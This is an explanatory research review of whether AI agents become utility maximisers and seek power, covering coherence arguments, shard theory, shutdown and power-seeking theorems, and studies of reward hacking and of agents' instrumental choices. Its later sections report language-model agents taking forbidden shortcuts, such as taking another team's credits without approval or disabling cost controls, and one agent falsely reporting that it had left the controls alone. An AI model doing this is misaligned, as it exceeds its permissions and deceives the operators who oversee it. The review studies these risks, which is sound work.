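If character is what carries over to new situations, developers have reason to shape it directly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for training to draw out, since fiction has many murderous computers but few AIs that are comfortable with being switched off.

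Explained reasons could help an assistant in cases that a rule doesn't cover, such as answers that are true but misleading. But a rule against false statements is easier to check, because a single false statement shows that the assistant has broken it.

Some evidence suggests that describing a character can help produce it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data led to better-behaved assistants. But Jose and Stastny found that a model can adopt a view without that view shaping what it learns from later experience. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this opinion when challenged. Yet when it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and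 0.55, higher than without the documents. In a separate test, a model trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did adopt those views after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more reliably than they can override old ones.

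## Whether agents without a utility function acquire one

Training may leave a system with preference gaps, several separate values or a particular character, but the system might not keep them. If such agents tend to become expected utility maximisers, the two predictions drawn from the utility-function model would still come true, only later. The change could come from contracts between an agent's parts, from those parts merging into a group with one utility function, from the agent's reflection on its own values, or from training and competition.

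### Contracts that close preference gaps

John Wentworth once defended the view that a market of traders, each with a utility function, could avoid exploitation without having a utility function of its own. Nate Soares persuaded him that the traders would sign contracts that gave the market one. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, applies this argument to any agent with incomplete preferences, using the example of two people who share a pizza:

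| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

In a simplified version of their setup, the pair are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy; if they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they keep what they have, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

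This contract would be bad for David if they were 75% likely to start with anchovy, because his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. The pair still end up with anchovy 75% of the time, but the other 25% is pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

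Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a lottery is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Once the agent has no such gaps in its preferences, its options fall into tiers that can be numbered in order of preference. This only ranks outcomes, and to maximise expected utility the agent must also satisfy the independence axiom. When a reader raised this, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it much.

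### Why a better choice rule makes the contract unnecessary

Thornley replies that the contract only fixes a bad way of choosing. The pair lose out because each vetoes trades one at a time. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The rule extends the one in *There are no coherence theorems*, under which the agent compared its choices only with options it had already turned down.

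In the first version of the pizza example, refusing both trades gives averages of 2 and 1.5, while accepting both gives 2.5 and 2, so an agent that applies the rule to its whole plan won't refuse both. It avoids the loss without a contract and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. An agent that doesn't look ahead may miss the gain, but it won't know it, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

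Petersen's theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* support this reply. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality already avoids dominated plans, so committing to complete its preferences cannot be a foreseeable improvement by its own standards.

Wentworth objects that the Caprice Rule completes the agent's preferences a little with each decision. Thornley agrees that past choices restrict later ones, but thinks completion could take a very long time or never happen. For example, the rule allows an agent to trade A for B, trade B back for A, and then refuse to trade A for a better version of B. If an agent with complete preferences made the first two trades because it was indifferent, it would have to accept the third. A critic points out that the agent might have wanted A all along and reached it indirectly. We would need to watch the agent make the same choices many times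 to tell these explanations apart.

Contracts also can't close every gap in an agent's preferences. If two people are stranded on an island and a rescue boat has space for one, neither will agree to let the other take it, and no later trade can reverse a death. Wentworth accepts that an agent gains nothing by settling its preference about a trade it will never be offered.

### Merging into a single maximiser

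A group of utility maximisers might still become one maximiser by adding up its members' utilities. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that it must do so under three conditions:

1. Each member's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's own preferences satisfy them too.
3. The group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' functions, plus a constant:

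W = Σ wᵢuᵢ + c.

If the group also prefers any gamble that is better for some members and worse for none, the weights can all be positive.

The theorem assumes that the group has a utility function and identifies that function. It does not show why the second condition should hold, and groups that decide by unanimity, majority vote or maximin can all violate it.

Richard Ngo thinks many groups would have good reason to reject the second condition. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to Alice or all of it to Bob, unless every division has the same weighted sum. They might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

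One critic replied that Alice and Bob should welcome equal weights if they don't yet know who will be cheaper to feed. Suppose their shared budget will buy three cakes for one of them or one cake for the other, and each is equally likely to be cheaper. If they split the budget, each can expect one cake. If they spend it all on whoever is cheaper, each can expect one and a half. Ngo answered that both would then have an incentive to lie about their costs, and that whoever turned out to be more expensive to feed would want to break the agreement.

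Another argument for merging doesn't assume the second condition. Suppose the members bargain once over a complete plan for the future, with lotteries allowed. If no other plan is better for one member and worse for none, their plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. A group that could foresee every situation and trusted its members to keep to the plan might well become a single maximiser.

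Real groups can't plan for every situation, so Ngo expects them to bargain over procedures. For example, two people can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece, and neither needs to know what the other wants. Under Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, the parts of a mind would settle on beliefs through a prediction market, bid in auctions for control over actions, and vote on values. The proposal is a sketch, and no theorem shows that bargaining leads to such a system. A critic suggested that the parts might pick a leader at random, which would turn the agent back into a maximiser. Ngo thinks most of the parts could find a much better deal.

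### Broader values and stronger shards

Reflection could produce a single utility function without bargaining. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent might come to see its values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might end up valuing power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might end up valuing whatever people would want under ideal conditions.

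In Ngo's account, the pull towards simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks are less constrained than brains in size and data. Training can also make values narrower. If an AI has learned to acquire resources, and further training rewards it only for acquiring money, it may end up wanting only money.

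A commenter asked why an agent that cares about several things would replace them with one broader value. The broader value might be a useful shortcut, but the agent would have no reason to follow it when it conflicted with what the agent really cared about. Ngo replied that narrow values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, so a capable agent will look for a way to make them precise. That seems right, but the agent could also do this by adding exceptions, as another commenter suggested, the way chess players learn when to break a general rule. A broad value also doesn't have to supply a utility function. Benevolence, for instance, doesn't specify how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

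Shard theorists expect the shards that behave most like agents to gain control over the others, because a shard that plans ahead can steer the agent away from situations that activate competing shards. A shard for staying healthy might lead someone to avoid the sweet shop, so the shard for eating sweets never becomes active and training never strengthens it. In a toy model from Lawrence Chan, each shard has a score, and the agent turns the scores into probabilities as a language model does when it picks a token. Two shards with equal scores each determine the agent's action half the time. If training adds three points to the score of the shard that plans and none to the other, the first determines the action 95% of the time.

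This mechanism works only while the agent is still learning. Avoidance doesn't itself weaken the shard for sweets, though training that penalises unused parts of the network may. Someone who has avoided sweet shops for years may still give in when one opens next door. The winning shard may also steer the agent toward several goals, and then its dominance does not give the agent a single utility function. Chan is unsure whether the process would look more like one shard taking over or several merging.

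### Pressure from training and competition

Training might close an agent's preference gaps even if the agent has no reason to close them itself. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could happen to an agent that doesn't look ahead, if a designer or a training process chooses its preferences with future results in mind. Thornley responds with an agent that chooses between A and B in two equally common environments. In one, choosing A means missing a better version of A; in the other, choosing B means missing a better version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance that it misses something better is

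0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Training would then have no reason to favour either option. If the first environment came up 60% of the time, always choosing B would cut the chance to 40%. To do better than that, the agent would have to look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule.

The effect of training depends on what it rewards. The DReST reward, for example, favours agents with a preference gap. Developers also commonly use methods that favour simpler networks, and Ngo expects these methods to encourage broader values. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that a simple tie-breaking rule is enough to make an agent with preference gaps act like a maximiser, and that developers would have to take care not to give it one.

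Competition between finished systems doesn't clearly favour single maximisers either. Ngo points out that countries often fall into dictatorship, but those that do tend to be overtaken by others. This analogy isn't evidence about AI, but it shows how an arrangement can be vulnerable from within and still do well against rivals.

### Consistency over long tasks

Studies of language models give a mixed picture of whether they become more coherent as they improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more consistent forced choices, but in the ladder experiment of Ajayi and colleagues, order did not improve steadily with size. Both studies looked at brief choices. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined what happens when models reason for longer or take many actions. They divided a model's error into two parts:

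error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose one coding model passes each test in a set on 90% of its attempts, while another always passes nine tests out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both have an average error of 0.1. The first has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is zero.

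Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

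Models reason for longer on harder questions, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but succeeded about as often.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step algorithm for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models' aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

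Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a system can pursue a stable goal clumsily, so inconsistent errors don't rule out a goal. In Hägele and colleagues' own experiment with the step-by-step algorithm, for example, the models had a single objective and their errors still came mostly from variance. Consistent errors also aren't proof of a goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question may simply have a false belief.

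Variance also shrank in proportion to the number of answers when Hägele and colleagues averaged several from o4-mini. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. An agent that acts in the world often can't undo a step and try again, but it may be able to notice and correct its mistakes. The tasks had clear correct answers, but Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

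The tested models all date from 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent at any given length. The results are still evidence that greater capability is not enough to make a system act consistently on one goal.

### What would keep the alternatives stable

An agent is likely to keep its motivations through reflection only if those motivations give it a reason not to change them. A lexicographic agent has such a reason, because it could expect to do worse on its highest objective if it began trading that objective against lower ones. A maximiser has the same kind of reason to protect its utility function. But the lexicographic agent has this reason only if its highest objective covers the future, which a rule to obey the present instruction does not.

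Thornley acknowledges that an agent may be indifferent to closing its preference gaps, because closing them would not lead it to do anything it now disprefers. Even a small saving in computing power might then be reason enough to close them. To keep the gaps, the agent would need a preference against closing them, or training that continues to penalise consistent choices between the unranked options.

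Agents that violate independence need to be able to stick to a plan. The taxi that maximises the lower of its average scores will toss a coin between a fast, dangerous ride and a slow, safe one. If the coin lands on the dangerous ride, the taxi would rather toss again, because a new toss would raise the lower average. It can act on the first toss only if it treats its earlier plan as binding. An agent whose utilities are redrawn at each choice has a related problem, because it could better satisfy its current utilities if it could control its later decisions.

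Values that depend on context are stable only if the shards that could overturn the arrangement between them have no incentive to do so. Letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece is an arrangement of this kind, but nobody has shown that training produces anything similar inside a network.

A disposition such as honesty has to apply to the agent's decisions about itself. A rule against telling lies does not forbid an agent from building a successor that lies, or from changing itself so that it lies. An agent with an honest character would probably refuse to do either, provided that the same character is active when it reflects. The experiments on conditional misalignment give some reason to doubt that it would be, since changing the format of an answer was enough to bring out a different character.

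## Which models still predict power-seeking

An agent can seek power without being an expected utility maximiser, so we have to check the power-seeking prediction separately for each model. The most exact versions of the prediction are theorems showing that, under certain conditions, more goals favour staying in operation and keeping options open than favour shutting down.

### Counting goals

Suppose an agent can shut down now, or stay on and later settle in one of three other end states. It cares only about where it ends up. We can assign four different rewards to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. If we know nothing about what the agent wants and treat all 24 as equally likely, the probability that it does better by staying on is 3/4.

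Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems based on this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Alex Turner, the lead author, later helped to develop shard theory. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and follows the best possible policy for its reward function. Reassigning any reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way gives a set of reward functions. If the agent can go left or right, and the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, then under some further conditions, at least as many functions in that set favour going right as favour going left.

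"Most goals" here means most reassignments of a given reward function, not most of those developers would use. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function.

They measure the power an agent has in state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and γ is the discount. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3.

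These models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, so agents that maximise average reward over an endless future tend to avoid it. This result depends on how patient the agent is. If it cares only about its next state, the end states it could reach later make no difference, and staying on is no more likely to be best than shutting down. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

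### Decision rules that can be retargeted

Real AI systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. In one example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed at once by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a maximiser goes left. If death's utility is swapped with either fruit's, it goes right.

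The prediction of power-seeking depends on someone being able to redirect the decision rule by changing its settings. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger one. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A has n rearranged versions that favour B, and no two of those settings share a rearranged version. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the four-end-state case, n is 3, which again gives a probability of 3/4 if all settings are equally likely.

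Many rules meet this condition. One picks an end state at random. Another tries different actions, learns their rewards and then repeats the best action. A third takes a number from one to six and goes to the ghost only if the number is one. A "stubborn" rule that always goes to the ghost does not meet the condition, because no setting changes what it does.

Counting settings can also give opposite predictions in the same environment, depending on whether the settings attach to outcomes or to actions. Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible opening moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder kills the player. Under a rule that scores final outcomes, the player climbs down for most settings, because survival makes many more outcomes possible. Under a rule that scores the moves themselves, the player usually dies, because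 four of the five moves are fatal.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, meaning that changing the rewards more easily changes what a system learns to do. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. An algorithm that explores several rooms could learn to fetch a sword instead of a key if someone swapped their rewards. The most useful methods can train a system for many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that such methods will eventually produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. But developers choose the rewards, so the share of systems that seek power may differ from the share of reward settings that lead to power-seeking.

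### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence on power. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent that assigns a degree of satisfaction to every way the world could turn out. Before we learn anything about its desires, we expect it to be equally satisfied with each world. We also consider its satisfaction with a world as likely to exceed our expectation by any given amount as to fall short by that amount, and we learn nothing about its satisfaction with one world from its satisfaction with another.

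Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as taking over the world's resources or calculating more digits of π. This holds even though resources are useful for calculating π, because a complete description of an outcome includes how the agent got there, and the agent may not want to interrupt its calculation.

When there are more than two acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If the agent's desires follow identical bell curves, the probability that an act is best increases with

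√(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for one that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. An agent that expects to disrupt the world, for example, might leave less to chance by ending its own existence.

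An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth to Gallow. We can't assume that a superintelligence would sacrifice little to get useful things, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what it wants.

A critic objected to comparing complete plans two at a time. Each plan may be as likely as not to be preferred to any other, yet most possible plans could begin by improving technology. Gallow agreed that having more plans begin with a step favours that step, but said these plans may also be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow didn't know which effect would be stronger.

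In the four-end-state case, the agent is always more likely to stay on than to shut down, because three of its four plans keep it on. This calculation is original to this reference and uses Gallow's assumptions with bell-curve desires, for an agent that commits to one plan. If all four plans are equally predictable, the agent stays on 75% of the time. If shutdown has a certain outcome and each of the other plans spreads its probability evenly over four worlds, the figure falls to 65%. Making those three plans even less predictable brings it closer to 50%, but never below. If shutdown is the unpredictable option, the figure can rise to 87.5%.

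Gallow's assumption of independence is also open to question, since an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. The bias towards preserving desires is disputed too. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### When nobody can say which option gives more power

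In some choices, the agent's goals determine which option makes it more powerful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves this with an example that has four possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

| | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
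|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one outcome it considers bad, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it considers good. We can't tell which option a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know how common each type is. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will do.

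Partial rankings can still predict power-seeking. If one option offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If extra resources expand what the agent can bring about in every direction, any expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose them, and will accept at least a small risk to get them. Near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is therefore attractive to almost any maximiser, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. These results predict much less in a world full of powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

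Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but is sceptical of the argument that advanced systems must become maximisers. These agents also don't necessarily gain power at other people's expense. For example, if several friends want the same pizza, but each would give way if another asked for something different, each has complete power over the order.

### From useful to catastrophic

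Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power is useful for almost any goal, separate support is needed for the claims that agents will pursue it and that they will go far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument for existential risk has to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

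Thorstad also questions whether counting states tells us much about motivation. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, all much like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make a dangerous agent harmless just by adding states. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see these states as nearly identical and value them alike, but then we can't predict behaviour by counting states unless we also know how the agent values them.

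Someone could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If this person's values were reassigned at random, most of the possible results would favour a crime. But their upbringing didn't assign values at random, so this doesn't show that the person was lucky to turn out decent. Training doesn't assign values to AI systems at random either.

These objections seem right about what the theorems prove. Counting is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about how a system acquired its goals, but evidence about its training should soon outweigh the count. Thorstad gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. That makes it unlikely that the model would misunderstand such an instruction, but one reply in a conversation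 is weak evidence about how an agent would act when breaking a rule helped it finish a task.

Neither the bank example nor Thorstad's objection to the shutdown theorems applies to an agent that wants only paperclips. The bank example therefore supports the alternatives to a single goal only if the agent's other values concern people and are strong enough.

### Gaps, layers and changing utilities

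We can roughly compare the models using the four-end-state case. The calculations below are also original to this reference. They assume we know nothing about the agent's goals except any part a designer has fixed, and they test only whether the agent stays on.

Start with incomplete preferences that come from two independent random utility functions. Staying on is required if both functions rank A above shutdown, or both rank B above it, or both rank C above it. Shutdown is required only if it comes first on both functions. The probabilities are

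- staying on required: 23/48, or 48%
- shutdown required: 1/16, or 6%
- either permitted: 11/24, or 46%.

How often the agent stays on depends on what it does when its preferences permit either option:

| Behaviour when either is permitted | Probability of staying on |
|---|---|
| Always shuts down | 48% |
| Tosses a coin between shutting down and staying on | 71% |
| Picks at random among the end states that no other beats | 75% |
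| Always stays on | 94% |

Gaps in an agent's preferences allow a safe default but do not guarantee one. An agent that chooses at random among the end states to which it prefers no alternative is exactly as likely to stay switched on as a maximiser with a random utility function.

Gaps matter more when staying on lowers utility. Suppose utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and staying on lowers them all by 0.25. A maximiser then stays on 50% of the time, while an agent with two utility functions has to stay on only 18% of the time.

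Gaps in an agent's preferences matter less when staying on leads to more end states. With two utility functions and 99 end states instead of three, staying on is required 95% of the time, because at least one of the 99 will probably beat shutdown on both functions. Adding functions makes staying on required less often. With three functions and the original four end states, it is required 28% of the time. If the agent has two functions that rank everything in opposite orders, neither choice is ever required. Thornley's POST agents are different because they have no preference between lives of different lengths, however many end states a longer life offers.

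An agent with several random objectives stays on with probability 3/4 if it combines them using a definite rule that treats all four end states alike. Each end state is then equally likely to rank first, and three of the four require staying on. This result holds for a weighted sum, maximin applied to each end state, and a lexicographic ordering with a random top layer.

The result changes when a designer chooses the top layer. For example, the two-layer robot that puts the current instruction first shuts down when told to. When no instruction favours any end state, all end states tie on the top layer, and a random goal on the lower layer again favours staying on with probability 3/4.

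If an agent redraws its utilities at every choice, it chooses to stay on 3/4 of the time on average and to shut down the rest. Among agents with random but fixed utilities, three quarters would always stay on and a quarter would always shut down. Since shutdown is permanent, the difference grows with every new chance to shut down. After ten chances, an agent with fixed utilities has a 75% chance of still running, while one that redraws them has a chance of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

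Foresight makes such an agent even less likely to stay on. If it knows that a fresh draw will later decide between A, B and C, then staying on is a lottery over the three. When utilities have a symmetric distribution, the lottery's average value is higher than the value of shutdown only half the time. The agent has less reason to keep its options open because it can't count on its later self to use them for its present goals.

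The uncertain robot in the off-switch game doesn't fit this calculation, because a request to shut down tells it something about its own goal.

### Influences and dispositions

For shards, we can't calculate the probability of power-seeking without knowing the situation. Suppose one shard favours finishing the task and adds 2 to the score of staying on, while another favours obeying operators and adds 4 to the score of shutting down. Under Lang's formula, the system stays on 12% of the time. If the shutdown request doesn't activate the second shard, the figure rises to 88%. To predict power-seeking, we would have to know which shards a real opportunity for power activates, and whether training rewarded gaining power in similar situations.

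The prediction also depends on what the shards respond to. If they favour particular actions, and the rewards for those actions were random, the agent would be as likely to shut down as to stay on, because there are only two actions. If they favour plans because of the predicted results, the number of end states matters and the probability of staying on returns to 3/4. A juice shard that began as a reflex and became a crude planner would have moved from the first case towards the second. Training that makes agents better at planning could therefore make them more likely to seek power, even if it doesn't give them a single goal.

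An assistant with a firm disposition not to resist shutdown resembles Turner and Tadepalli's stubborn rule, because changing its other goals doesn't change what it does about shutdown. But the training process can still be retargetable, since the same methods could have taught the assistant to resist. We therefore need to know which dispositions training produces and whether they hold in unfamiliar situations. A disposition about shutdown also doesn't determine whether the assistant will take other people's money. An honest and considerate character might refuse to do that, but one with different traits might not. The fitness-seeker and schemer models predict power-seeking most directly, because the AIs they describe want influence or need it for something else.

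Tarsney briefly considers agents that dislike power-seeking itself. If we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than an attraction to power. We do know something about a system that developers have trained to accept human control, though not necessarily how well the training worked.

### Power for its own sake

Turner has also suggested a route to power-seeking that requires neither random goals nor a maximiser. Developers train agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining access, money or computing power. Each success strengthens the computations that led the agent to acquire these things. Those computations may encode the aim of gaining power for the user's task or for the agent itself. Both aims lead to the same actions in training, so rewarding those actions can strengthen either. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the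 agent will come to value power for its own sake.

Agents that valued power for its own sake would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. They might also take power in unfamiliar situations where it served no larger plan. A critic replied that this looks like ordinary prudence. A good agent buys some spare computing power in case something goes wrong, as people buy insurance, without knowing exactly how it will help. The critic added that every plan depends on parts that simply act, as a muscle does when it contracts. Turner answered that the claim is about the whole agent, which would value power even though none of its parts was an agent.

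The two accounts differ on whether an agent will take power it can't use. An agent that wants power only for its task has no reason to take such power, while one that wants power for its own sake does. To prevent the second motivation, Turner proposes rewards that depend partly on the network's internal activity, because rewards for behaviour alone can't separate the two motivations.

### What language-model agents do

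Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether ten language models would take this kind of action during ordinary computer work. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to stop a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. It can reduce its use of the service and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it has to save a training run that is about to end. It can request an extension or disable the cost controls.

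The researchers ran every task in eight variants, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total. Automatic checks of the files and systems recorded whether the agent had taken the shortcut, and the team corrected two results by hand. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the rates for six of the variants. Some of these rates were calculated from the published differences.

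| Variant | Share of runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Policy is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect. The researchers reviewed the transcripts of the 86 cases and confirmed 83. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In one run with that procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and expected the finance department to sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

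The two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17% of runs, and the other eight models took it in 2.2%. Two of those eight, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. In 69 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits before it acted, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the cases. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the cost controls and then reported that it had left them alone.

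These results fit seeking power to complete a task better than seeking power for its own sake. When the shortcut was allowed but useless, agents took it in only one of 210 runs. Models that strictly put policy first would not have committed the violations in the blocked variant, so at least some of the models lack that priority or don't keep to it under pressure. In a smaller follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced use of the shortcut from 13 of 18 runs to 4. So did an approved way to report that the official procedure was blocked, which suggests that the agents were often looking for some way to finish.

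The overall rate of 5.1% isn't an estimate of how often agents seek power. The published differences imply that 18 of the 86 cases occurred where the shortcut was allowed, and some tasks involve ordinary rule-breaking more than survival or resources. The tasks are also short and have no lasting consequences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, but seven small tasks give an agent few opportunities to show it.

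### Verdicts

The figures for staying on assume random goals, except where the table says otherwise.

| Model | Staying on in the four-end-state case | Does it still predict power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed utility function | 75% | Yes, for patient agents that care about outcomes and whose goals we don't know |
| Incomplete preferences from two independent functions | Required 48%, forbidden 6%, optional 46% | Less strongly; the agent's way of choosing between unranked options decides much of its behaviour |
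| POST | Chosen at random when the agent can fix its length of life for certain | Not costly resistance to shutdown, if the agent is neutral; other kinds of power remain useful |
| Several objectives, including a random top layer | 75% | Yes |
| Strict priority for the current instruction | 0% when told to shut down | Not open disobedience; it may still influence which instructions it receives |
| Utilities redrawn at each choice | 75% per choice, or 50% with foresight | Only weakly over long periods, because the agent can't rely on its later choices |
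| Uncertainty about what a human wants | Depends on how well informed the human seems | Not while the agent expects to learn from the human's decision |
| Influences that depend on context | No single figure | Where the active influences favour gaining power, or plan for results that require it |
| Dispositions of a whole policy | No single figure | For characters that want power or need it, but not for those that reliably refuse it |

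## How much value would survive in a future shaped by such an AI

According to the value fragility thesis, if an AI gained control of most of the world's resources and its values differed even slightly from ours, the future it built would be worth almost nothing to us. But an AI that cares mainly about something else might still leave people a share of the resources. How much we would lose depends on how the AI combines its aims and on whether a small share would satisfy most of what people care about.

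### Three premises

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that share almost all human values but lack one. A mind that never gets bored replays a single excellent experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when there is no friend. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky objects to these futures because they are pointless, not because they are strange. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose goals no human could understand.

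The essay leaves most of the supporting argument to Yudkowsky's earlier posts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since separated the claims involved. In simplified form, the argument has three premises:

1. *Different values.* The AI's values differ at least slightly from ours, even after reflection.
2. *Intense optimisation.* The AI searches very widely for the future that its values rank highest, and brings it about.
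3. *Divergence at the extremes.* The future that ranks highest by one set of values ranks low by a slightly different set.

The first premise is modest, since an AI trained to be helpful and honest could easily learn slightly wrong versions of both ideas. Carlsmith notes that reflection might make different starting points converge, but we can't count on that. The premise also applies to differences between people. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter points out that human moralities vary a great deal, so a future based on a weighted sum of them could still horrify some of us. Anyone who accepts the strongest form of the fragility thesis should expect most other people's ideal futures to be nearly worthless too.

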